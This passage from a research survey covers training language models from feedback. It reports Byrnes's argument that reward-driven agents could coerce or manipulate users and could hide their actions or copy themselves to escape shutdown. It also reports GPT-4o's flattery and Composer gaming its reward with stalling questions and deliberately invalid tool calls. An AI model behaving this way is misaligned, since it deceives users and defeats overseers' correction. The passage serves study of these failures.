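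User feedback is supposed to correct such behaviour. Byrnes replies that if the feedback is part of the reward, the agent can force the user to give good feedback, or change the user so that they give it willingly. He imagines the reward's adjustable weights as a 100-dimensional space and calls it a snake pit, because if every reward in it leads a powerful agent to do something terrible, a clever way of choosing among them doesn't help. He doesn't prove that they are all bad, but he invites people to write down a reward function and promises to show how an agent could game it.

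Today's developers deal with specification gaming by trial and error. In the boat-racing game *Coast Runners*, an agent scored points by going round in circles while on fire. Developers can respond by changing the reward, for example by adding points along the course, and training again. Byrnes expects this approach to keep working and making money until agents can plan well enough to treat the correction as an obstacle. An agent that expects its programmers to shut it down might plan around this by hiding what it is doing or copying itself elsewhere.

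He also warns against judging such agents by the apparent kindness of chatbots. Most people are kind partly because of innate social drives, and language models learn much of their behaviour from human text. An agent that learned almost entirely from reward would have neither source of kindness. It might watch someone queue for ice cream and learn that queuing leads to ice cream, without wanting to respect the queue.

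### Can correction come in time?

One commenter on Byrnes's essay suggested that a supporter of Silver might reply that the proposal is incomplete, but that researchers will be able to improve it step by step before any agent can do irreversible damage. Silver had said something similar on a podcast. He didn't claim to have the answers, but expected that a system that understood people's distress would change course as soon as it made too many paperclips. The main disagreement is probably over whether trial and error will be enough, which depends on dangerous behaviour showing up early, while people can still recognise and stop it. Byrnes thinks there may be early warnings, but that developers will train away the visible behaviour and congratulate themselves.

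Another commenter suggested that early training could prevent the problem. While an agent is still weak, any attempt to force good feedback out of people would get bad feedback, so the agent should learn that coercion is bad. Byrnes replies that a capable learner would also discover when coercion works, just as AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, learned that losing a queen is usually bad but also learned when to sacrifice one.

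But Byrnes's own account of addiction gives the commenter some support. Agents of this kind choose plans with a *value function*, a learned estimate of how much reward a plan will bring. Many people avoid addictive drugs because their present values count against trying them, even though the drugs would feel good. Since they never try the drugs, the experience never changes their values. An agent might avoid manipulating people for the same reason. But an aversion can just as easily protect a bad goal from correction, and Byrnes says that nobody has a method for reliably producing the good kind of aversion.

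A third commenter thought commercial pressure would force developers to solve specification gaming. Agents that write impressive but useless papers, or code that passes its tests but doesn't work, aren't worth much, so developers would need a solution to make more capable systems. Byrnes replied that they can often avoid the problem by waiting. A person could press a reward button only after the money from the agent's work has reached the bank and passed every check. The agent then has a reason to do the work properly, at least until it can seize the button. Waiting doesn't help where people can't recognise success even afterwards. Byrnes's example is alignment research, where bad arguments have persuaded experts for years.

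For ordinary feedback, this point supports Silver and Sutton. The owner of the broken plate smiles when they come home but may be furious a week later. Feedback that arrives after the consequences are visible is harder to game than an immediate reaction, although the delay makes credit assignment harder.

Shortening the agent's planning horizon would protect users in a different way. An agent that cares only about the next hour has little reason to spend months gaining power over its user. Knox and Stone's TAMER agents went further and sought only immediate approval. This also makes elaborate manipulation pointless, though an agent could still win approval with a quick compliment. Byrnes accepts that a short horizon could help but thinks it gives up the long-term planning that makes these agents valuable.

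### Explanations and answers to questions

The objection applies in full when a system is trained to increase a signal that comes from a person and can influence that signal without doing the task well. This includes signals given in words. If developers sort comments into positive and negative and reward the positive ones, a system can earn praise by flattery, just as it can earn smiles. Yudkowsky's chirping speakers are an example involving speech.

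Training that uses what a comment says is less open to this objection. Imitation learning from language feedback, for example, trains a model on a draft rewritten to follow the comment, so it doesn't reward the first draft for getting a pleasant comment. But commenters can correct only the faults they notice. Suppose they notice 90% of obvious faults and 10% of hidden ones, and each round removes exactly the faults they notice. After three rounds, 0.1% of the obvious faults remain and 73% of the hidden ones. The model would look much more reliable than it is, even though nobody rewarded it for deceiving anyone.

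Reactions are also less exposed when a system treats them only as evidence of what the person wants, as Cui and colleagues' taxi did. An agent like this has no reason to produce a smile for its own sake. If its model of how people react is right, it can't even expect to push its beliefs in a chosen direction, because by the rules of probability the average of its possible later beliefs equals its present belief:

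E[P(m | x)] = P(m)

Here m is a possible reward function and x is the reaction still to come. This protection depends on an accurate model of reactions. If the model treats a drugged smile as an ordinary one, the agent will draw the wrong conclusion. The method also assumes the person's wishes stay fixed, so it doesn't address a system that could change them.

How strongly the objection applies to answers that a system requests depends on what the system gains from them. In the off-switch game, the robot lets a person decide because its goal is the outcome that is best for that person, so misleading them would defeat its purpose. A robot that is rewarded for finishing tasks but needs permission to start them loses reward if permission is refused, and describing a risky plan in soothing words may help it get a yes. Asking what a mentor would do leaves less room for persuasion because the robot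 has no plan of its own to promote, though it can still leave out facts. Plaut and colleagues' guarantees don't cover this danger because they assume the mentor has a fixed policy that the agent can't influence.

### What researchers can test now

The most dramatic parts of the argument concern systems much more powerful than today's. Filling the galaxy with smiley faces would require advanced nanotechnology, and forcing a user to exercise for life would require the power to defeat anyone who tried to help them. Byrnes's prediction of complete indifference to people concerns agents whose behaviour comes almost entirely from reinforcement learning. In 2025, he thought the apparent niceness of language models was some evidence that they really were nice, but he expected that evidence to weaken as reinforcement learning shaped more of their behaviour.

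Other premises don't depend on such power. Researchers can check whether a reward model gives high scores to outputs unlike anything in its training data. Byrnes mentions that if developers drop the usual penalty for drifting from the original model and train hard against a reward model, a language model can end up repeating a single word that happens to score well. Fooling the recogniser in this way is fairly harmless, because anyone can see that the output is useless. A manipulated user is harder to spot, since the ratings look good and the user may be content.

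In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o because it flattered users. To detect manipulation, researchers need a measure of success that the system can't influence, such as a fact that they know and the user doesn't. They can then compare a model trained on users' approval with a copy without that training, and experiments have begun to do this. The comparison matters because bad behaviour alone doesn't reveal its cause. Byrnes points out in *Steve Byrnes's Shortform* that a released model usually isn't receiving reward when it lies to a user, so the lie doesn't show that training rewarded lying.

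Researchers could also test the hope that early training protects people from manipulation. They could penalise a model for manipulating simulated users while it is still bad at doing so, then make manipulation easier and more rewarding, and see whether the model starts again.

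## Does a written comment teach more than a score?

A comment can contain more information than a score, but this helps only if the model learns that information in training. In 2023, Imitation learning from Language Feedback did this by fine-tuning a model on drafts rewritten to follow people's comments. Newer methods combine comments with reinforcement learning. Researchers usually compare these methods with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method that learns from scores alone.

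In GRPO, a model attempts the same problem several times. In its simplest form, each attempt gets an *advantage* equal to its score minus the group's average, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that attempt. If two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each passing attempt gets +0.75 and each failing one gets −0.25. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

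### Rereading an answer with the feedback in view

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which calculates a separate advantage for each token. The model answers a question and receives feedback, such as an error message. The same model then rereads its answer with the feedback in view, and SDPO records how probable each token has become. This is much faster than writing a new answer. The model that has the feedback is called the self-teacher, and a token's advantage is the log of its new probability over its old one:

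advantage = ln [ P(token | question, feedback, answer so far) / P(token | question, answer so far) ]

In one example, the model is asked to write a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. It writes "range(1, n + 1)", which includes n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." Suppose the feedback lowers the probability of "n + 1" from 0.6 to 0.1 (the figures are invented). Its advantage is then ln(0.1 / 0.6) = −1.79. If the probability of a plain "n" rises from 0.3 to 0.8, its advantage is +0.98, even though the model never wrote it. The rest of the answer stays about as probable as before, so its advantages are close to zero. The feedback therefore locates the mistake and points to the fix. With GRPO, the model would have learned nothing if every attempt in the group had made this mistake.

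Training then moves the probabilities the model assigns without seeing the feedback toward those the self-teacher assigns. Because the self-teacher is a version of the same model, it can improve during training, but it can also drift. When the self-teacher copied every change to the model immediately, training eventually broke down, and accuracy on a coding test never rose above 36.1%. Accuracy reached 48.8% with a self-teacher frozen at the start, and 50.6% with one that improved slowly while staying close to its starting point.

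### SDPO's results in coding and science

Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 131 coding contest problems from the LiveCodeBench v6 benchmark. They gave it error messages from running its code on some of each problem's tests. On the full set of tests, SDPO reached 48.8% and GRPO 41.2%, up from 27.9% before training. SDPO needed a quarter as many attempts to reach GRPO's final accuracy. Since the model was trained and tested on the same problems, this is better evidence of faster learning on those problems than of greater skill on new ones.

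The error messages account for only part of the gain. If another attempt at the same problem had succeeded, the self-teacher saw that solution too. Hübotter and colleagues compared what the self-teacher could see, after 60 training steps:

| What the self-teacher saw | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Error messages | 39.9% |
| A successful attempt by the same model | 42.6% |
| Both | 48.3% |
| Both, plus the attempt under review | 44.5% |

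With only error messages as feedback, SDPO did about as well as GRPO, which trained for slightly longer. Error messages were most useful alongside a correct solution. In a separate test on science questions and tool use, the self-teacher was given successful attempts but no written feedback, and SDPO still averaged 70.2% on new questions, compared with 66.6% for GRPO.

SDPO also gained from giving each token its own advantage. When the researchers averaged the advantages over each answer, so that all its tokens got the same value, as they do in GRPO, SDPO still beat GRPO, but by less.

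The benefit depends on how well the model can use feedback. SDPO's lead over GRPO was small for the smallest Qwen3 models and grew with size up to 8 billion parameters, the largest tested. With an older model of 1.5 billion parameters, SDPO did worse than GRPO. This fits the earlier finding that small GPT-3 models could rarely follow a comment.

The case for written feedback is strongest on problems that a model almost never solves. Hübotter and colleagues tested SDPO on nine problems that Qwen3-8B had less than a 3% chance of solving even once in 64 attempts. A score-based method can't start learning on such problems until its first success, but SDPO can learn from the error messages of failed attempts. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for repeated independent attempts and 35.6% for keeping the error messages in the conversation without any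 training.

### Training on revisions and predicting critiques

After training, a coding assistant can often still get error messages by running its own code, but models usually no longer get people's comments, and users want a good answer the first time. Song and colleagues call this setting, where text feedback is available only during training, Reinforcement Learning from Text Feedback. The obvious approach, having the model practise revising its answers after critiques and rewarding both attempts, did little to improve the first attempt on most of their tasks, so they developed two methods that target it directly.

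The self-distillation method has the model answer a question, read a critique and write a revision. Training then makes the model more likely to produce good revisions when it sees only the original question. Unlike SDPO, the method uses a newly written answer and a score for that answer.

The score needs a suitable baseline, the number that training subtracts from it. If the baseline is the average score of the revisions, good critiques can destroy the signal. Suppose the model makes eight attempts and each revision is right with probability p = 0.95. The chance that all eight revisions get the same score is

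p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸ = 0.95⁸ + 0.05⁸ ≈ 66%

So in about two-thirds of groups, every advantage is zero and the model doesn't change, even though it may still get the question wrong without help. Song and colleagues instead subtract the average score of the *first* attempts. If two of the eight first attempts were right, each correct revision gets 1 − 0.25 = +0.75. If all the revisions are right, their advantages are zero only when all the first attempts were right too.

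In theory, each revision should also be weighted by its probability without the critique divided by its probability with it. This weight is the product of the ratios for each token. If each of 200 tokens is 3% less probable without the critique, the weight is 0.97²⁰⁰, or about 0.002, so a few revisions with large weights can dominate training. Song and colleagues could calculate this weight, unlike the similar one in Imitation learning from Language Feedback, but training was more stable and worked better without it.

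Their other method, feedback modelling, trains the model to predict the critique of its own answer, alongside ordinary reinforcement learning. Song and colleagues argue that this improves the answers because it teaches the model to represent features of a problem that it couldn't learn from rare successes. Before training, their model solved one type of puzzle in 0.1% of attempts, so a score would rarely signal success, but every failure could produce a critique. A model trained this way can also criticise and revise its own answers later, although the improvement levels off after a few rounds.

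The learner was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, wrote the critiques. The table shows how good the first attempts were, without feedback:

| Task | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with practice at revising | Training on revisions | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
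| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500 | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| AIME 2024 (harder maths) | 2.5% | 5.8% | 2.5% | 8.8% | 8.3% |
| LitBench (stories, out of 10) | 4.2 | 6.8 | 6.4 | 8.8 | 8.4 |
| WritingBench (out of 10) | 5.7 | 5.9 | 6.3 | 6.7 | 6.4 |

Critiques produced very large gains on two of the three puzzles and a modest gain in mathematics, where the improvement over GRPO on AIME was three percentage points, or about one of its 30 problems. The puzzles are very repetitive, so a critique of one attempt can apply to many later ones. The stories improved a lot on LitBench, but a language model graded them. The gain was smaller on WritingBench, which also covers other kinds of writing.

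To test whether the wording mattered, Song and colleagues replaced each critique with only a statement of whether the previous answer was correct. Their self-distillation method then did worse on both the logic puzzles and MATH500, so the chance to try again does not fully explain the improvement.

### Comparing the methods under the same conditions

Results from different research groups are hard to compare because the models, tasks and feedback differ. *MulFeRL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used several methods to train models on the same mathematics problems, with GPT-4o writing all the comments. It then tested the models on eight mathematics, science and reasoning benchmarks without giving them feedback.

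The MulFeRL method collects a comment only when all eight attempts at a problem fail, which leaves GRPO with nothing to learn from. The model then gets the comment and up to two more rounds of attempts. If only some of the new attempts succeed, GRPO can learn from the difference between them. If all of them succeed, MulFeRL compares them with the failures from the previous round. The comment is never used as a reward, and the model learns only when a program confirms that a new answer is correct.

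With Qwen2.5-7B, SDPO averaged 38.8% and Song and colleagues' critique prediction 39.1%, so comments gave neither method an advantage over GRPO, which learns from scores and averaged 39.6%. MulFeRL reached 46.3%. With the newer Qwen3-4B, SDPO and critique prediction did slightly better than GRPO, and MulFeRL again did much better.

The comparison probably understates what SDPO can do. Li and colleagues trained a version that gave the self-teacher the attempt under review, which had lowered accuracy in Hübotter and colleagues' experiments. They also don't appear to have given it successful attempts, which had been the most useful single ingredient. MulFeRL also used more compute, because it makes extra attempts after failures.

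Other experiments by Li and colleagues come closer to isolating what written comments add. They used MulFeRL to train one Qwen2.5-7B model on full comments and another on only right-or-wrong verdicts. At test time, both could revise an answer once after a verdict. The model trained on comments scored 47.3%, and the other scored 43.1%. With Qwen3-4B, the scores were 69.1% and 64.4%. The models therefore learned more from full comments than from verdicts alone, which raised their scores by four to five percentage points.

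Some of that gain could come from GPT-4o's knowledge, because a comment by a stronger model can reveal how to solve a problem, much as a worked solution would. Li and colleagues also spent the same amount of money on GPT-4o answers for the model to imitate, without any comments on the model's own mistakes. Qwen2.5-7B trained this way reached 44.1%, an improvement over GRPO about two-thirds as large as MulFeRL's. The proportion was similar for Qwen3-4B.

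They also varied who wrote the comments for Qwen3-4B. Without comments, GRPO scored 61.2%. Critique-GRPO, another method in the table, has the model refine its answers using critiques.

| Who wrote the comments | SDPO | Critique prediction | Critique-GRPO | MulFeRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A smaller model (Qwen3-1.7B) | 57.9% | 58.4% | 58.2% | 61.3% |
| The original Qwen3-4B | 60.1% | 59.7% | 61.4% | 65.6% |
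| GPT-4o-mini | 60.8% | 62.4% | 62.1% | 66.8% |
| GPT-4o | 61.5% | 62.8% | 63.7% | 68.4% |

MulFeRL beat GRPO by more than four points even when the model's own starting version wrote the comments, so its gain doesn't depend entirely on a stronger model. But for the other three methods, comments from the smaller model were worse than no comments. Poor comments may harm MulFeRL less because it checks whether a comment led to a correct answer before the model learns from it.

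### Why a better-informed teacher can make a model worse

SDPO rests on the idea that moving the model toward the self-teacher should help, because the self-teacher has more information. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) proved that this can fail even when the self-teacher earns a higher average reward than the model.

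Their counterexample has three possible actions: an excellent one worth 1, a mediocre one worth 0.5 and a bad one worth 0. The following figures are invented to show how it works. The model usually takes the mediocre action, while the self-teacher nearly always avoids it:

| | Excellent | Mediocre | Bad | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 5% | 80% | 15% | 0.450 |
| Self-teacher | 60% | 1% | 39% | 0.605 |
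| Model after a small SDPO-style step | 8.6% | 69.3% | 22.1% | 0.432 |
| Model after mixing in 10% of the self-teacher | 10.5% | 72.1% | 17.4% | 0.466 |

An idealised SDPO step multiplies the model's probability for each action by the ratio of the self-teacher's probability to the model's, raised to a power (0.1 here), then rescales the results to add up to 100%. The step sharply cuts the probability of the mediocre action, and most of the freed probability goes to the bad action because the model already took it three times as often as the excellent one. The reward falls, even though every probability moves toward the self-teacher's.

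Agrawal and colleagues propose a method called DistIL, which uses a different measure, forward cross-entropy, of the distance between the model and the self-teacher. A small step then approximately mixes the model's probabilities with the self-teacher's, as in the last row. If the self-teacher is better than the model on average, so is the mixture. The proof assumes that steps are small, the model is flexible enough to move in the self-teacher's direction, and the partial answers it encounters stay the same during the step.

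DistIL also corrects a weakness in SDPO's credit assignment. Suppose a program fails on line 30 because of a plan the model chose on line 1. SDPO compares probabilities one token at a time, so it may penalise line 30 but not the plan. DistIL also makes early tokens less likely if they lead to later disagreement between the model and the self-teacher.

In practice, DistIL improved moderately on SDPO. On LiveCodeBench, DistIL scored 48.2%, SDPO 46.7% and GRPO 40.5%. After five hours of training, Qwen3-8B averaged 76.1% across four sciences with DistIL and 73.0% with SDPO. Agrawal and colleagues saw SDPO become unstable in some subjects, but it still usually beat GRPO. The theorem shows that SDPO can make a model worse, but these experiments suggest that it often doesn't.

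The failures are clearer in mathematics. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with SDPO and gave the self-teacher full worked solutions. The model's score on AIME 2024 fell by about 40%, while GRPO raised it from 54.7% to 56.0%.

They trace the loss to how the model reasons when it is shown the solution. On a set of difficult problems, its answers averaged 13,054 tokens without help and 1,873 with a full solution in view. Words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check" fell from about 183 per answer to 9. A model has little need to question its reasoning when it can see the solution, but it must do so to catch its mistakes when it can't. Hübotter and colleagues had presented SDPO's shorter answers as an advantage, citing a GRPO-trained model that wrote "Wait" 25 times and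 kept repeating the same reasoning.

Kim and colleagues tested their explanation by fine-tuning the model on 800 of its own correct answers. Its AIME score fell from 54.8% to 51.0% when it had written the answers without help, and to 20.2% when it had written them with the solution in view. Both sets contained only correct answers, so the difference came from the style of reasoning. The damage may be smaller when the training tasks are narrow, which could explain why SDPO helps in chemistry.

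More informative feedback can therefore be worse for training if the model won't have that information later. Giving the self-teacher only the final write-up of a solution, without the long reasoning behind it, reduced the harm. A short comment on one mistake contains even less information, so it might do less harm than a solution, but these experiments didn't test comments.

Other papers report similar problems. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review of this type of training for mathematics, identifies the main failure as collapse, a gradual narrowing of the ways a model can reason. *Why Does Feedback-Augmented Self-Distillation Fail to Improve Retrieval-Interleaved Search Agents?* (2026) describes agents that did better with feedback in view but didn't reliably keep the improvement without it. They fell back on standard search patterns that had little to do with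 the question. In safety training, *Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026) finds that answers became much shorter and proposes preparing the teacher with ordinary fine-tuning first.

Combining comments with scores is one defence. A score can show that a revision is wrong even when the self-teacher favours it, and MulFeRL and the methods of Song and colleagues both use scores this way. A simple blend isn't always better, though. When Hübotter and colleagues added GRPO's advantages to SDPO's, their smallest model improved considerably but the larger ones got slightly worse.

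### Work that no program can check

Most of these experiments use mathematics, code or puzzles, where a program can check the answer. Comments would be more valuable for work without such a check, such as a story or a research plan. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) used comments on this kind of work to build a better reward model.

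An expert writes detailed assessments of some of the policy's outputs, including scores. A weaker model learns to reproduce the whole assessments and then serves as the reward model. As training continues, the policy starts to find outputs that the reward model scores highly but the expert would not, so the expert assesses a fresh batch and the reward model learns from it. For comparison, Ye and Benton also trained directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 assessments.

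For short stories by Qwen3-8B, the method achieved about 80% of the improvement with up to 20 times fewer assessments, and all of it with three times fewer. For research plans by Claude Haiku 4.5, it achieved the full improvement with ten times fewer. Reward models that learned only the expert's scores were much less robust, and for the stories the policy learned to exploit them sooner. Explanations can therefore improve training even when the policy itself learns from a number. But the "expert" was Claude Opus, a stronger language model standing in for a person, and it wrote a long, careful assessment every time.

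Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide some of the little recent evidence from human-written comments in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*. They trained reward models that compare two answers, write a critique and choose the better one. Such a model can choose correctly half the time by guessing. Existing models often paired the right choice with a flawed critique (26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet).

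Wang and colleagues therefore gave a model extra reward if it chose correctly and its critique made the same main points as a human one. For both models they tested, this worked better than rewarding the choice alone, and the lead was steady after about 70 training steps. The human critiques also seemed to contain something that language models missed. In a check of 49 examples, GPT-5 mini correctly judged whether a critique was sound only 49% of the time on its own, but 86% of the time when it could compare the critique with a human one.

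This is encouraging, but it concerns models that judge answers, so it doesn't show that a chatbot learns to write better answers from human comments than from the same people's scores. Wang and colleagues also reduce each human critique to a yes-or-no match before using it as a reward, which discards most of the detail that SDPO is designed to use.

Human comments could be better or worse than the feedback in these experiments. People may know things that no model or test program does, but they can also blame the wrong cause. When Li and colleagues gave their trained Qwen2.5-7B model comments with false diagnoses at test time, it scored 44.8%, compared with 46.3% with no comment. They didn't report what happens when a model trains on such comments, though training could make the mistakes permanent. Hübotter and colleagues warn that SDPO may fail with misleading feedback, and they leave open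 whether it works for open-ended writing.

People also can't supply comments at the rate these methods use them. A run of 400 steps, with 16 problems per step and eight attempts per problem, produces 51,200 attempts. At a minute per comment, one person would need about 850 hours to respond to them all. MulFeRL needs fewer comments because it collects them only for problems on which every attempt failed, and Ye and Benton's reward model applies each assessment to many later outputs. Comments could also come from what people already write to chatbots, and researchers have begun applying SDPO to those conversations.

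## Do users' remarks in ordinary chats make a model better?

Chatbot users comment on a model's answers every day without being asked. Someone who gets a reminder for the wrong day may reply "No, I said Tuesday, not Thursday", which identifies the mistake and corrects it. But that person only wants a correct reminder and has no reason to give fair or complete feedback. Researchers disagree about whether training on such remarks improves a model.

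The five types of remark reveal different amounts:

| Type | Example | What a model could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | "Actually, I wanted a table" | The answer missed the request |
| Error, with correction | "No, I said Tuesday, not Thursday" | The fault and the fix |
| Error, without correction | "That is incorrect" | Something is wrong somewhere |
| Asking for clarification | "Are you sure?" | The answer left a doubt or a gap |
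| Praise | "Great, thanks" | The answer was acceptable to this user |

Estimates of how common such remarks are vary widely. Liu and colleagues annotated every user message in 109 conversations from WildChat, which gave people free access to ChatGPT in exchange for their logs, and LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection from a site for comparing models. In later turns, more than half of the users' messages contained a remark on an earlier answer. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, had a language model sort 10,000 WildChat follow-ups and found far fewer remarks. The model classed 17% as complaints, 1% as praise and 82% as neither.

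Much of this gap comes from differences in definitions and samples. Peng and colleagues counted only explicit feedback. Liu and colleagues took their LMSYS conversations from an earlier dataset in which every conversation contained some feedback. Long conversations are also unrepresentative, since many probably run long because the first answer failed. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, classed 27% of user messages in WildChat as new attempts with feedback, but 83% of messages after the fifth turn.

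Finding the remarks automatically is harder than counting them by hand. GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the remarks in the fully annotated conversations, and 39% of the messages it flagged weren't remarks. Developers with a million conversations can miss many remarks and still have enough to train on, but false alarms end up in the training data. Newer and larger models seem to do better. Peng and colleagues checked 200 messages by hand and found that their classifier, gpt-oss-120b, was usually right when it reported a complaint or praise.

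### Praise and complaints as scores

The simplest way to use chat remarks is to make praised answers more likely and criticised answers less likely. But Liu and colleagues found that in both LMSYS and WildChat, the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones, partly because some users praise a model for answering a request it should have refused. In LMSYS, many of these prompts were attempts at jailbreaking, or getting a model to break its rules, and users praised the model to encourage it to continue. The WildChat results were more encouraging, since praise there tended to follow clear and demanding prompts.

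Complaints can also mislead. Peng and colleagues used chat remarks to train a reward model. They sorted the remarks into four levels, from outright rejection (1) to explicit satisfaction (4), and discarded neutral messages. This left about 186,000 examples. For each answer, the reward model estimates the probability that the user's reaction y is above each level, and adds these up:

score = 1 + P(y > 1) + P(y > 2) + P(y > 3)

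If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, the score is 2.7.

Some of the complaints came from users whose requests the model had rightly refused. Peng and colleagues found and corrected about 572 of these, or 0.3% of the data. When they skipped this step, their smaller reward model's accuracy fell from 90.4% to 28.5% on test cases where refusing was right, and rose from 72.0% to 97.0% on harmless requests, where the helpful answer was right. The model had apparently learned to give refusals low scores in general. Liu and colleagues had found that refusals made up less than 3% of answers and were about equally common before complaints and before other messages. But even rare complaints can do great damage if they supply most of the evidence about how to handle dangerous requests.

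With the corrections, the remarks were useful. Peng and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write several answers to each prompt, then trained it to prefer the answer their reward model scored highest over the one scored lowest. The trained model's average on six benchmarks rose from 58.1% to 62.6%. The same training with ArmoRM, an established reward model that learned from ordinary comparisons, reached 60.4%. Scores also rose on mathematics questions with known answers, so the gains didn't come only from writing answers that another language model rates highly. Reward models trained on data from more users were also better, even with the same number of examples.

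### Using the content of a complaint

Reducing a complaint such as "No, I said Tuesday, not Thursday" to a score discards its most useful part, the correction. Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of such complaints helps. For answers that had drawn complaints, they had GPT-4o-mini write two new versions, one from the original request alone and one that also drew on the old answer and the complaint. They then fine-tuned two older 7-billion-parameter models to produce one version or the other from the conversation without the complaint.

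The table shows the results for 20,000 WildChat conversations. MT-Bench has 80 short questions that people designed as a test, and WildBench has longer, more complex requests from real users. WildBench scores can be negative.

| Test | Model | Before training | New answers that ignore the complaint | New answers that use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Vicuna-7B | 6.09 | 6.38 | 6.86 |
| MT-Bench | Mistral-7B | 3.09 | 5.77 | 6.32 |
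| WildBench | Vicuna-7B | 26.0 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| WildBench | Mistral-7B | −19.0 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint helped on the short questions and hurt on the long ones. With LMSYS conversations, it made little difference on MT-Bench and again lowered both scores on WildBench. Much of the improvement over the original models came simply from imitating the stronger GPT-4o-mini.

Liu and colleagues suggest an explanation. This training teaches a model to answer a request as if it had already read the user's next message. Guessing at unstated wishes may help when a request is short and vague, but WildBench requests usually spell out what the user wants, so a model that adds its own guesses may follow the requests less closely.

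Jin and colleagues made a similar comparison and found more benefit from the remarks. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rewrote its own answers, so there was no stronger model to imitate, and training taught it to prefer each rewrite to the original. They also gave it a short description of each user's tastes (a "persona"). For later conversations from 100 users, a language model judged whether each user would prefer Llama's answer to ChatGPT's original one. Llama's answer won 32.5% of the time before training, 46.3% after training on rewrites that ignored the remarks, and 52.0% after training on rewrites that used them. On two standard benchmarks, using the remarks added about one point or less.

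Most of the gain depended on a filter that discarded poor rewrites, using a reward model trained on ordinary preference data. Training on rewrites that used the remarks added 23.4 points in the user-based evaluation and 17.7 on the standard benchmarks with the filter, but only 2.5 and 3.3 without it. Training on rewrites that ignored the remarks had added about 14 points in the user-based evaluation, so the filter seems to have mattered more than the remarks.

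Ten people also compared answers and preferred the trained model's to the original's in 72.6% of cases. They didn't compare it with the model trained without the remarks, so their votes don't show how much the remarks helped.

### Rereading an answer after the user's reply

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) uses the user's next message as feedback, without any rewriting. It applies SDPO, in which a model recalculates how probable each word of an answer is with the feedback in its context. In one example, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer, gets a whole sentence and replies "I said YES or NO only." With that reply in context, the extra words become less probable, and training makes the model less likely to write them next time.

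The researchers trained four models on about 50,000 exchanges from 14,000 conversations. In AlpacaEval, a language model compares a model's answers with those of a fixed reference model. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, and the Arena-Hard column covers difficult coding and mathematics prompts.

| Model | AlpacaEval | IFEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
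| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 |
| Olmo3-7B, early version | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 |
| Olmo3-7B, later version | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 |

Most of the changes are small. IFEval has 541 prompts, so Qwen3-8B's gain there is about six more correct answers. The one large gain, by Qwen3-4B on AlpacaEval, came with a loss on the hard prompts. But the models improved fairly consistently, and not by copying the answers in the logs, which older GPT models had written. When Kleine Buening and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on those answers directly, its AlpacaEval score fell to 18.9.

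These conversations came from WildFeedback, which keeps the roughly 3% of WildChat with signs of feedback, such as dissatisfaction or requests for changes. When trained on an equally large random sample of WildChat, Qwen3-8B still rose to 50.7 on AlpacaEval but fell from 14.0 to 13.4 on the hard prompts. SDPO partly protects against irrelevant messages. If someone gets a draft email and then asks what 27 times 4 is, the question hardly changes the probability of any word in the email, so the model learns almost nothing from it. This doesn't protect the model against relevant remarks that are wrong or malicious, and Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that SDPO can't distinguish benign signals from adversarial ones.

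A relevant reply is also less useful if the user couldn't see what the system did. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) examines agents that work through several steps with a user. It suggests that the user's next message helps when it reveals the result of the previous step, for example when a customer reports that a suggested repair failed. A customer may not know whether an agent working inside a database did the right thing. Adding credit for users' reactions improved results on several tasks but worsened them on a collaborative travel-planning task.

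#### Learning from live users

All of these experiments used stored conversations, but some systems learn while people are using them. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) describes software that trains a personal agent on its user's corrections and repeated requests while the agent keeps working. Cursor does something similar with its coding model, Composer. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that the company can release a new version as often as every five hours. In a test with live users, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%.

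This evidence comes from people doing real work, but fewer complaints don't necessarily mean the model's work has improved. At one point Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because the reward didn't penalise it for code it hadn't written. It also learned to make deliberately invalid tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because the developers were discarding examples with invalid calls. Jackson and colleagues noticed both behaviours and changed the training.

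### Do LLM judges miss the improvement?

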